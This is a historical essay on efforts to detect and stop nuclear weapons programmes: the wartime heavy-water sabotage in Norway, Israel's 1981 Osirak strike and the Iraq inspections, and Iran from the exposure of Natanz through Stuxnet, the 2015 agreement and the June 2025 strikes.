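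The Germans decided to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany. The shipment was most vulnerable on the railway ferry across Lake Tinn, where three saboteurs planted a bomb the night before it sailed. They chose a Sunday because few people travelled then, but the explosion still killed 14 Norwegians and four Germans. Most of the barrels contained no more than 1% heavy water.

By the time of the first attack, Germany had decided against a bomb. The army had concluded early in 1942 that uranium research would not affect the war and handed it to a civilian council. In June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, accepted that a bomb was out of reach and backed the V-2 rocket. The Allies had signs of this decision but kept them so secret that the people planning the attacks could not use them. Neither Tronstad nor the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, whom the Allies also consulted, knew that a bomb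 could be made with plutonium. They could not work out how many years Germany would need to build one, so they could not judge how urgent the attacks were.

### What Alsos and Farm Hall revealed

An American unit code-named Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how far Germany had got towards a bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers that convinced him Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. Alsos collected some 400 secret reports and found no trace of even preliminary bomb development. In April 1945 it reached Heisenberg's last experimental reactor, in a rock cellar at Haigerloch in southern Germany. The reactor contained about 1,400 kg of heavy water and had never sustained a chain reaction.

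The Americans then blew up the laboratory before handing the area to the French, their allies. Waltham attributes this partly to lingering fear of Germany and partly to worries about commercial competition after the war. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project late in 1944 when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. Hardly anyone else left. The project had enormous momentum by then, and the United States was still fighting Japan.

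The British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. The prisoners included Heisenberg and Kurt Diebner, who had administered the uranium work for the army (Walker, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*). Goudsmit had led Heisenberg to believe that the Americans had not worked on uranium, so the prisoners expected their own research to be valuable. When news of Hiroshima came in August 1945, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic. Popp and colleagues conclude from the transcripts, which Britain released in 1992, that he had never tried to calculate how much uranium a bomb needs.

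The Allies had feared a German lead that did not exist. The Germans had failed to detect the American project, the largest weapons project in the world, though they had wondered whether there was one. Heisenberg argued in 1942 that Germany should continue its research because the Americans were probably doing the same. The historian Mark Walker thinks that when Heisenberg met Bohr in Copenhagen in 1941 and told him about the German work, he was hoping to learn how far the Americans had got.

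### How much the sabotage mattered

Historians disagree about whether there was anything for the sabotage to stop. Walker thinks the German and American projects were comparable until the summer of 1942, when the Americans began to invest on an industrial scale and the war began to wreck German research. He believes the German scientists did what they could with the materials they had, and that whether this counts as trying to build a bomb depends on how "trying" is defined.

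Popp and colleagues reject this, arguing that Germany never had an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so its leaders had no basis for deciding to build a bomb. In their view, a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, and it could barely have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started a determined programme around mid-1940. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) gives the account most favourable to Heisenberg, in which he realised that a bomb would take many years and was glad to be spared the moral choice.

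The heavy-water figures are hard to reconcile with the suggestion in Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* that the months lost to sabotage at Vemork may have prevented a German victory. Even if the Germans had kept and purified all the heavy water they lost in the commando raid and on the ferry, they would have had about 2,400 kg, well under their own estimate of what one reactor needed. They might have achieved a chain reaction in a small experiment, since the one at Haigerloch came fairly close with 1,400 kg. A bomb would still have required a powerful reactor, a plant to extract the plutonium and a workable design, none of which Germany had.

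The Manhattan Project helped create the legend. According to *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015), the project's publicists played up a "race with the Germans" after Hiroshima, and two days after the bombing the New York Herald Tribune ran a story on Vemork that exaggerated how close Germany had been to building a bomb.

The commando raid is easier to defend than the air raid or the sinking of the ferry. The planners knew that Germany wanted heavy water but not how far its research had got, and a few men could destroy the supply with little risk to anyone else. The air raid and the sinking together killed 40 people, most of them Norwegian civilians, more than a year after Germany had given up on a bomb.

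The more important result of the suspicion was the Manhattan Project. Most of its founders would not have proposed it if they hadn't feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. By the time they learned that the German project was behind, they had nearly finished a bomb, and the Soviet Union, which had learned of their work through spies, was building its own.

### The Franck Report and the Baruch Plan

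Some of the project's scientists predicted this second race. On 11 June 1945 seven of them in Chicago, led by the German refugee James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government a report. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead through secrecy or by buying up the world's uranium, because other countries would catch up within a few years. They thought safety would depend on an international agreement with real inspection, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to reach it. They proposed instead to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. Five days later a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

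In January 1946 the UN General Assembly voted 47–0, in its first resolution, to create an Atomic Energy Commission. Its task included proposing how to eliminate atomic weapons and protect states that complied against those that cheated. By March, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed that an international authority own or manage all the dangerous stages of atomic energy production. The committee did not trust inspection alone, because the same mines and plants can serve reactors and bombs, and inspectors would have to judge what each owner intended. Under its plan, an inspector who found a country running its own enrichment plant would have proof of a violation, whatever the plant's purpose.

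Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no state should be able to use its veto in the UN Security Council to block its own punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

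Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He refused to give up the veto because the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN, and the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection against being outvoted. The Soviet government also objected that foreign inspectors and managers would interfere in its economy. They would also have learned where its uranium and factories were while the Americans still had their bombs. The United States tested one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 July, during the talks.

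In *AI 2027*, the country that is behind wants a freeze and the leading country refuses. In 1946 the United States was ahead and proposed a freeze itself, but on terms that would have stopped the Soviet Union first. The Soviet government wanted the American bombs destroyed before it accepted controls, so each side was protecting itself against cheating and leaving the risk to the other. Stalin was also determined to have a bomb, so softer American terms might not have stopped him. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946.

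Five days later the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the plan needed Soviet consent to work and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The talks continued for nearly three more years. On 16 September 1949, 18 days after the first Soviet atomic bomb test, the council voted to send the commission's latest resolutions to the General Assembly, with the Soviet Union abstaining again.

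## Iraq, 1981–2003: an air strike, hidden work and a mistaken suspicion

When the Allies attacked German heavy water, they knew little about how far German research had got. Israel knew far more about the Iraqi reactor it bombed in 1981, because France was building it openly under contract and Iraq had agreed to international inspections. The strike destroyed the reactor, and Iraq then worked on a bomb in secret for ten years. Inspectors dismantled that programme after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to stop a suspected new programme that did not exist.

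### What inspectors checked in 1981

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. In return they may use civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate on disarmament. In 1981 safeguards mainly covered nuclear material that states had declared. Inspectors measured the material, sealed it and installed cameras so they would notice if any went missing. In practice they did not search for undeclared sites, so a government could pass every inspection while building a secret plant elsewhere.

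### The strike on Osirak

Iraq first asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). France refused and in 1975 agreed to supply Osirak, a 70 MW research reactor that was much less suitable for making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step" towards an Arab atomic weapon. That statement, and Iraq's part in the 1948 and 1973 wars against Israel, gave Israel reason to be suspicious without any leak.

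Israel first asked France to cancel the sale of the Osirak reactor to Iraq, then fed alarming stories to the press, and then turned to sabotage, as Bennett Ramberg recounts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. On 6 April 1979 explosives damaged the reactor core in a French warehouse as it awaited shipment. Bombs went off at the offices of French and Italian suppliers, and assassins killed three scientists working on the project. France delivered the reactor anyway. Iranian jets attacked the site in September 1980, at the start of the Iran–Iraq War, but hit "only secondary buildings", according to a CIA report quoted by Fields (2025) in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

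In October 1980 Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, proposed an air strike on Iraq's reactor to his security cabinet. His deputy and the head of military intelligence were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a raid would succeed. Begin overrode them, saying there would not be another Holocaust in this century. He wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing a working reactor could release radioactive material. On 7 June 1981 eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

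Twelve days later the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted 15–0 to condemn the attack. In *Resolution 487* (1981) the Council noted that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities and that the IAEA had found them satisfactory. Israel had not joined the NPT. The Council called the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA.

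It attached no penalty, and Israel did not comply. The General Assembly was still repeating the demand five years later, in *Resolution 41/12*. Arab states did not retaliate either, and The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force* concludes that Israel suffered no real consequences.

### Could the reactor have made a bomb?

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced, most of them collected by Reiter, imply very different waits for the 6 kg that a Nagasaki-type bomb needed:

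| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 6 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 6 years |
| Iraq, 1979 | 2 kg | 3 years |
| France | 4 kg | 18 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 9 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the strike, 2004 | 25 kg | About 3 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical, and thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce one warhead. All of these estimates assume that nobody noticed the work. To make enough material for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in a building where French technicians worked every day. Iraq would also have used more fuel than research required, and France could have cut off the supply.

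Defenders of the strike answer that Iraq could have obstructed the inspectors. It kept them out for a few months in 1980, saying the Iranian raid had made the site unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. This reply is convincing for the 1980s, but Iraq had agreed to have the French there only until 1989.

France had also delivered about 12 kg of weapons-grade uranium as fuel in 1980, which the raid did not remove. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to turn this fuel and other enriched uranium into a bomb, but ran out of time. Israel was therefore right that Iraq might break its promises, although the fuel was a more immediate risk than the reactor.

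Arms Control Wonk (2005), a specialist blog, followed up Reiter's footnotes and found that Iraq's nuclear scientists said unanimously that Osirak was not part of a secret weapons programme. But in private meetings between 1978 and 1981, Saddam repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconciles these accounts by arguing that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it ever obtained a better reactor free of inspectors.

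### A larger programme, out of sight

In September 1981 Saddam brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the NPT, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Soviet intelligence taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their plants, while IAEA inspectors kept checking the sites Iraq had declared.

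On 17 August 1981 the US State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in nuclear weapons, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

Reiter reports that the programme had 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. He does not give the period each sum covers, so the staff numbers are easier to compare. Both sets of figures come from Jafar and Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi scientist, whom a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating his experiences. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes a lower figure of 5,000 people from the journalist Bob Woodward, which would still be more than twelve times the staff before the raid.

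People who think the strike worked usually point to how long it delayed Iraq's nuclear programme. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the delay was up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, thought a shorter delay had been enough, because it left Saddam without a bomb when the Gulf War came. Tamsett stresses that losing Osirak forced Iraq to enrich uranium, which proved extremely difficult. Hamza's statements are awkward for both sides, since he also said that without the attack Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990.

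In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources and accepts part of Tamsett's argument. She finds that the attack pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but also that it triggered a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist". By her account, Iraq's efforts before the raid had drifted without clear political direction.

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, which enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas, and planned 1,000 more. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraq as on the threshold of a nuclear capability when the war interrupted its work, while Reiter emphasises that its scientists still had not solved several bomb-design problems.

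On balance, the evidence favours Braut-Hegghammer over Barak. Uranium enrichment was slower than making plutonium in a large secret reactor, but Iraq had no such reactor in 1981 and Osirak was a poor substitute. Nobody can know whether Saddam would have started a serious programme a few years later even without the strike. His decision to invade Kuwait stopped the programme he did start, and the Israeli planners could not have counted on that.

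### What other attacks achieved

For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps gathered the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state had attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered doing so. They then used a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is related to an outcome while allowing for the others.

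States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two had divergent foreign policies. Fear of retaliation or condemnation did not seem to deter them. The coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If there were no relationship, a result at least that strong would turn up by chance about five times in 1,000. In 2020, other researchers reran the original code on the original data and got the same result. This confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases, which often depends on judging whether a government "seriously considered" an attack. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, includes Egyptian plans against Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, American plans against China in the early 1960s, and an Indian raid on Pakistan that Indira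 Gandhi approved and then called off.

*Attacking the Atom* (2011), by Kreps and Fuhrmann, examined 16 attacks to find out whether they work. The cases ranged from the wartime sabotage in Norway to Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007. Peacetime strikes caused modest delays, while those made during wars between states had less effect because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

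Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) note in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that only the raids on Iraq and Syria took place in peacetime. Their finding about peacetime strikes therefore rests on two cases. In both, Israel hit a country with a single crucial site, and historians dispute the effect of the Iraq raid. Fuhrmann and Kreps count France's refusal to help Iraq after 1981 as a benefit. Reiter accepts that the raid made France balk at rebuilding Osirak, but thinks this mattered little because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and inspectors would have stopped Iraq from misusing it.

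The delays came when the attacker struck long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. If the attacker waits for better evidence, the target may spread out and hide its work. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps also thought an attack on Iran was unlikely, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought an open war, but Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

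### How inspectors found the hidden work

American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear plants in 1991 but missed others because the Americans didn't know about them. In April the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear disarmament, and a new commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest.

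Iraq's first declarations left out its enrichment programme. In late June, intelligence from a defector and satellites led a team under the American inspector David Kay to a military site near Fallujah. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed lorries carrying away calutrons, the large electromagnetic machines Iraq had been using to enrich uranium. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. In September, Kay's team found documents in Baghdad on bomb design, and Iraqi guards held the team in a car park for four days to stop it from leaving with them. Some of the secret work had been done at Tuwaitha, the same complex as Osirak, close to buildings that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly.

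These inspectors could go almost anywhere without warning, which ordinary safeguards had never allowed, and Iraq was a defeated country under heavy sanctions. Over the next few years, the inspectors destroyed the enrichment plants and removed the weapons-grade uranium, including the French fuel that had survived Israel's bombing.

Iraq still hid a good deal, especially about biological weapons. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq led inspectors to hundreds of thousands of pages on a chicken farm. It also admitted for the first time that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and it disclosed the 1990 crash programme. Kamel told inspectors that he had ordered the banned weapons destroyed and that none were left. Politicians later cited his defection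 as proof that Iraq could fool inspectors, but they seldom mentioned this statement. He went back to Iraq in 1996, and the regime had him killed within days.

The IAEA responded to its failure in Iraq with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit undeclared places to clear up questions, often with a day's notice, and take dust samples that can reveal secret enrichment. These rules would have made Iraq's work in the 1980s much harder to hide, but the protocol is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline to sign it.

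### The case for war in 2002–03

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not readmit them for almost four years. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if nobody stopped it, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The British government claimed that some Iraqi weapons could be ready within 45 minutes of an order.

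The nuclear claim relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while experts at the US Energy Department thought they were for ordinary rockets. The State Department's intelligence branch disputed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Much of the claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied.

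In November the Security Council voted 15–0 to give Iraq a final chance to comply, and inspectors returned later that month. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, complained in January that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament. On 7 March he reported better cooperation, including the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and said that the remaining work would take months. The same day the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Documents that purported to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries.

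In February, millions of people had protested against a war. France, Germany and Russia opposed it, and the United States and Britain gave up seeking a second resolution to authorise it. They invaded on 20 March with smaller contingents from Australia and Poland. The White House listed almost 50 supporting governments, but most sent no troops to the invasion. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

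The Iraq Survey Group, which employed more than 1,000 people to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. Searchers found old chemical shells but no stockpile. Saddam had hoped to resume some of the work once sanctions ended, so the suspicion was more accurate about his intentions than about what he was building.

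### Why Iraq could not clear itself

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without keeping full records. When inspectors later compared the weapons Iraq had made with those it had used or destroyed, the totals did not match. For example, Iraq said it had used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an air force document suggested that it had dropped only 13,000. The other 6,500 might have been hidden, or the gap might have been a bookkeeping error, and Iraq could not settle the question by producing bombs that no longer existed.

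South Africa, which had built six nuclear bombs, convinced inspectors in the 1990s that it had dismantled them by opening its sites and production records. But its government wanted everyone to believe it, whereas Saddam wanted Iran, which he had fought for eight years, to think that he might still have banned weapons.

Iraq's record of concealment also weakened the evidence in its favour. Suppose an official thinks it 90% likely that Iraq has a hidden programme and that inspectors would miss such a programme 80% of the time. If they then search and find nothing, the probability becomes

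(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 88%

The search has hardly changed the official's mind. If inspectors would miss a hidden programme only 20% of the time, the same empty search would lower the official's estimate to 64%. After 1991 and 1995, officials had good reason to start out highly suspicious and to expect inspectors to miss things. American intelligence had also underestimated Iraq before the Gulf War and did not want to repeat the mistake. More months of inspection, which Blix had said he needed, would have made a miss less likely.

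## Iran since 2002: exposure, sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

In August 2002, an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building a plant that could enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Other states have since responded with inspections, sanctions, a computer worm, assassinations, a negotiated limit on its nuclear programme and two bombing campaigns. Iran has never tested a nuclear bomb, but since June 2025 nobody outside the country has been able to check what became of its most highly enriched uranium.

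### The exposure of Natanz

On 14 August 2002 Alireza Jafarzadeh, a spokesman for the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about two secret nuclear sites (Jafarzadeh, 2002, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*). He said one was near Natanz, hidden behind a front company and a supposed anti-desertification project, and the other, a heavy-water plant, was near Arak. He named managers and gave street addresses. His organisation was the political arm of the People's Mojahedin, an armed opposition group that the United States then listed as terrorist, so it had contacts in Iran but good reason to exaggerate.

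Jafarzadeh was right about the locations, but his group thought Natanz was a plant for making reactor fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, studied commercial satellite images and concluded that the site was more likely to hold gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. Jafarzadeh also claimed that Iran produced and stored more biological weapons than any other country in the region, but nobody has confirmed this.

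American intelligence already knew about both sites. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) relies on the trade journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported that US analysts had suspected the sites for about a year and had given the IAEA their coordinates by the middle of 2002. The post suggests that someone then leaked the information to the exiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* mentions a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence leaked it. A government that wanted the sites exposed would have had good reason to use exiles, because it could then avoid revealing its own sources. The Americans, for instance, had reportedly recruited a member of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which supplied Iran with centrifuge technology.

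Iran may not have broken any rule by building its Natanz enrichment plant in secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows enrichment under inspection, and under the reporting rules Iran then followed, it did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. When inspectors visited in February 2003, Iran had installed more than 100 centrifuge casings in a pilot plant and planned over 50,000 centrifuges for the main one, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003). It later emerged that Iran had clearly broken the rules by not reporting that it had imported uranium in 1991 and used some of it to test centrifuges.

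The IAEA took another 12 years to conclude, in December 2015, that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work until 2009. US intelligence had already judged in 2007 that Iran stopped the weapons work in the autumn of 2003. Iran denies that it ever wanted a bomb. If the two assessments are right, the suspicion was correct, and Iran shelved the coordinated effort about a year after the exposure, shortly after American troops occupied neighboring Iraq.

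### How the six powers held together

Britain, France and Germany negotiated first. In late 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol, the stricter inspection rules the IAEA had written after its failure in Iraq. The arrangement broke down in 2005, when Iran resumed preparing uranium for enrichment. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012) describes the inspections of those years as among the most intensive in the agency's history. In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27–3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China voting in favour.

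These two joined the United States and the three Europeans in a negotiating group of six. The Security Council then passed six resolutions:

| Resolution | Date | For–against–abstaining | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Demanded that Iran suspend enrichment |
| 1737 | December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Banned trade in nuclear and missile technology, froze assets |
| 1747 | March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Banned Iranian arms exports |
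| 1803 | March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Allowed inspections of suspect cargo |
| 1835 | September 2008 | 15–0–0 | Repeated the demands |
| 1929 | June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran |

The six wanted different things from Iran, but they could agree on a narrow demand that it suspend enrichment and other sensitive work until it had satisfied the inspectors. They also offered it trade and help with civilian nuclear power. Russia and China made every draft milder. Russia was building a nuclear power plant for Iran at Bushehr, which the resolutions exempted. China bought Iranian oil, and none of the resolutions banned oil sales. The United States and the European Union could accept weak UN measures because they could add their own, and in 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil.

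It also helped that the American, British and French leaders revealed a second hidden site in September 2009, an enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant four days earlier. A US official said that Iran had done so only because it knew it had been caught, but Common Dreams (2009) argued that US intelligence did not know Iran's reason.

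The six powers negotiating with Iran faced their hardest test in May 2010, when Brazil and Turkey got Iran to agree to send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. The six had proposed a similar swap months before, but Iran had since made much more enriched uranium and planned to keep enriching, so they went ahead with sanctions. Brazil and Turkey cast the only two votes against the sanctions in the UN Security Council.

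By 2013 Iran was exporting less than half as much oil as in 2011, and Iranians had elected Hassan Rouhani, who promised to get the sanctions lifted. The sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to bargain, but they did not stop it from going from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000.

### Stuxnet

During the negotiations, somebody attacked Natanz with a computer worm, later called Stuxnet. The worm made centrifuges run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. According to IAEA records, Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 and early 2010. It replaced most of them within months.

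The worm became public because it spread too far. In June 2010 a small Belarusian security company found it on a customer's computer in Iran, and by that autumn it had infected around 100,000 machines. Researchers in several countries analysed it and worked out that its target was an enrichment plant. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in November that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. In 2012 the *New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had built the worm together. Neither government has acknowledged this. Iran spent months dealing with broken machines without knowing it had been attacked, which would have been impossible with an air strike.

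The officials behind that report thought the operation had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Two scholars who studied the inspection records in 2013 thought it had achieved much less. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, pointed out that Natanz produced more enriched uranium per month in 2010 than before, and suggested that the attack may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix. Jon Lindsay judged the damage similarly in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, and stressed that the attackers had to keep it small because wrecking many centrifuges at once would have revealed the worm.

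A delay of some months is easier to believe than one of two years. This model of centrifuge broke down so often that Iran may have replaced up to a tenth of them in a normal year, so a loss of 1,000 is not far above ordinary wear. Those who argue for a longer delay can respond that Iran might have expanded faster without the attack, and that it had a limited supply of the special materials for new centrifuges. The operation may have mattered more because it gave Israel, which was considering air strikes at the time, a reason to wait.

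Other attacks were more violent. Assassins killed at least four people linked to the nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012, and in 2020 killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, its most important weapons scientist. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet.

### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran and the six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran agreed to:

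- enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, suitable for power stations, for 15 years;
- keep no more than 300 kg of this material in gas form, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, for 15 years;
- use only 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, all of them an old model, for ten years;
- stop enriching uranium at Fordow for 15 years and disable the core of the reactor at Arak;
- apply the Additional Protocol, and let the IAEA monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mines for 25.

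If Iran objected to inspectors visiting a suspect site, the agreement gave the parties up to 24 days to settle the matter. Its monitoring of mines and workshops was just as important, because a secret plant needs uranium and centrifuges.

The negotiators designed these limits around breakout, here the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Weapons-grade means about 90% uranium-235. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, and one bomb takes about 5,000 of them if the starting material is natural uranium. Iran's old centrifuges each did about 0.9 units a year, so

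time = 5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years

Starting from the permitted stock would have saved Iran a month or two. The United States wanted a breakout time of at least a year, up from two or three months before the agreement, so that other states could notice and respond. Breakout time did not include the time to build the bomb itself.

The agreement also dealt with the danger that Russia or China would use a veto to protect Iran if it cheated. Resolution 2231, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), ended the earlier sanctions resolutions. But if any party complained of serious cheating, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. This "snapback" clause would lapse with the rest of the resolution in October 2025, ten years after the agreement's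 adoption.

Iran sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and the IAEA repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the agreement's limits. Critics objected that the agreement did little about missiles, and that its most important restrictions were temporary, so Iran would eventually be free to build a large enrichment industry. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored US sanctions, which also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran. The other five powers stayed in, so the coalition that had confronted Iran was now divided over the US decision.

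Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them one at a time. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. A country enriching to 60% has done nearly all the work for a bomb. Going from 60% to 90% takes only about 60 more units per weapon, a little over 1% of the total. Negotiations to restore the agreement failed. When the IAEA's board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of 60% uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

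### June 2025

The IAEA had meanwhile opened a second investigation. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, date the first to 2002–2015 and the second to 2019 onwards. The second began after Israeli agents stole an archive of Iran's old weapons work from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and it concerned uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran's failure to explain the traces amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The board would have needed to pass another resolution to report this to the Security Council.

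Israel attacked the next day. American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the fighting stopped on 24 June. Iran reported more than 1,000 deaths, and Israel killed over a dozen nuclear scientists. Israel called the attack pre-emptive and said it had evidence that Iran was making weapon components. The Cipher Brief noted that the US intelligence community and the IAEA had long thought that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. If they were right, the attack was preventive, meaning that it was aimed at a possible future threat rather than an imminent one.

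Judging by the IAEA's figures, there was good reason to worry about how much uranium Iran had. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, almost 49 times the 2015 limit. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to 60%. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one weapon, so

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

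or about ten weapons. JINSA's *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025), from a Washington group that favours a hard line on Iran, estimated that Iran could have raised all of it to 90% in less than a month.

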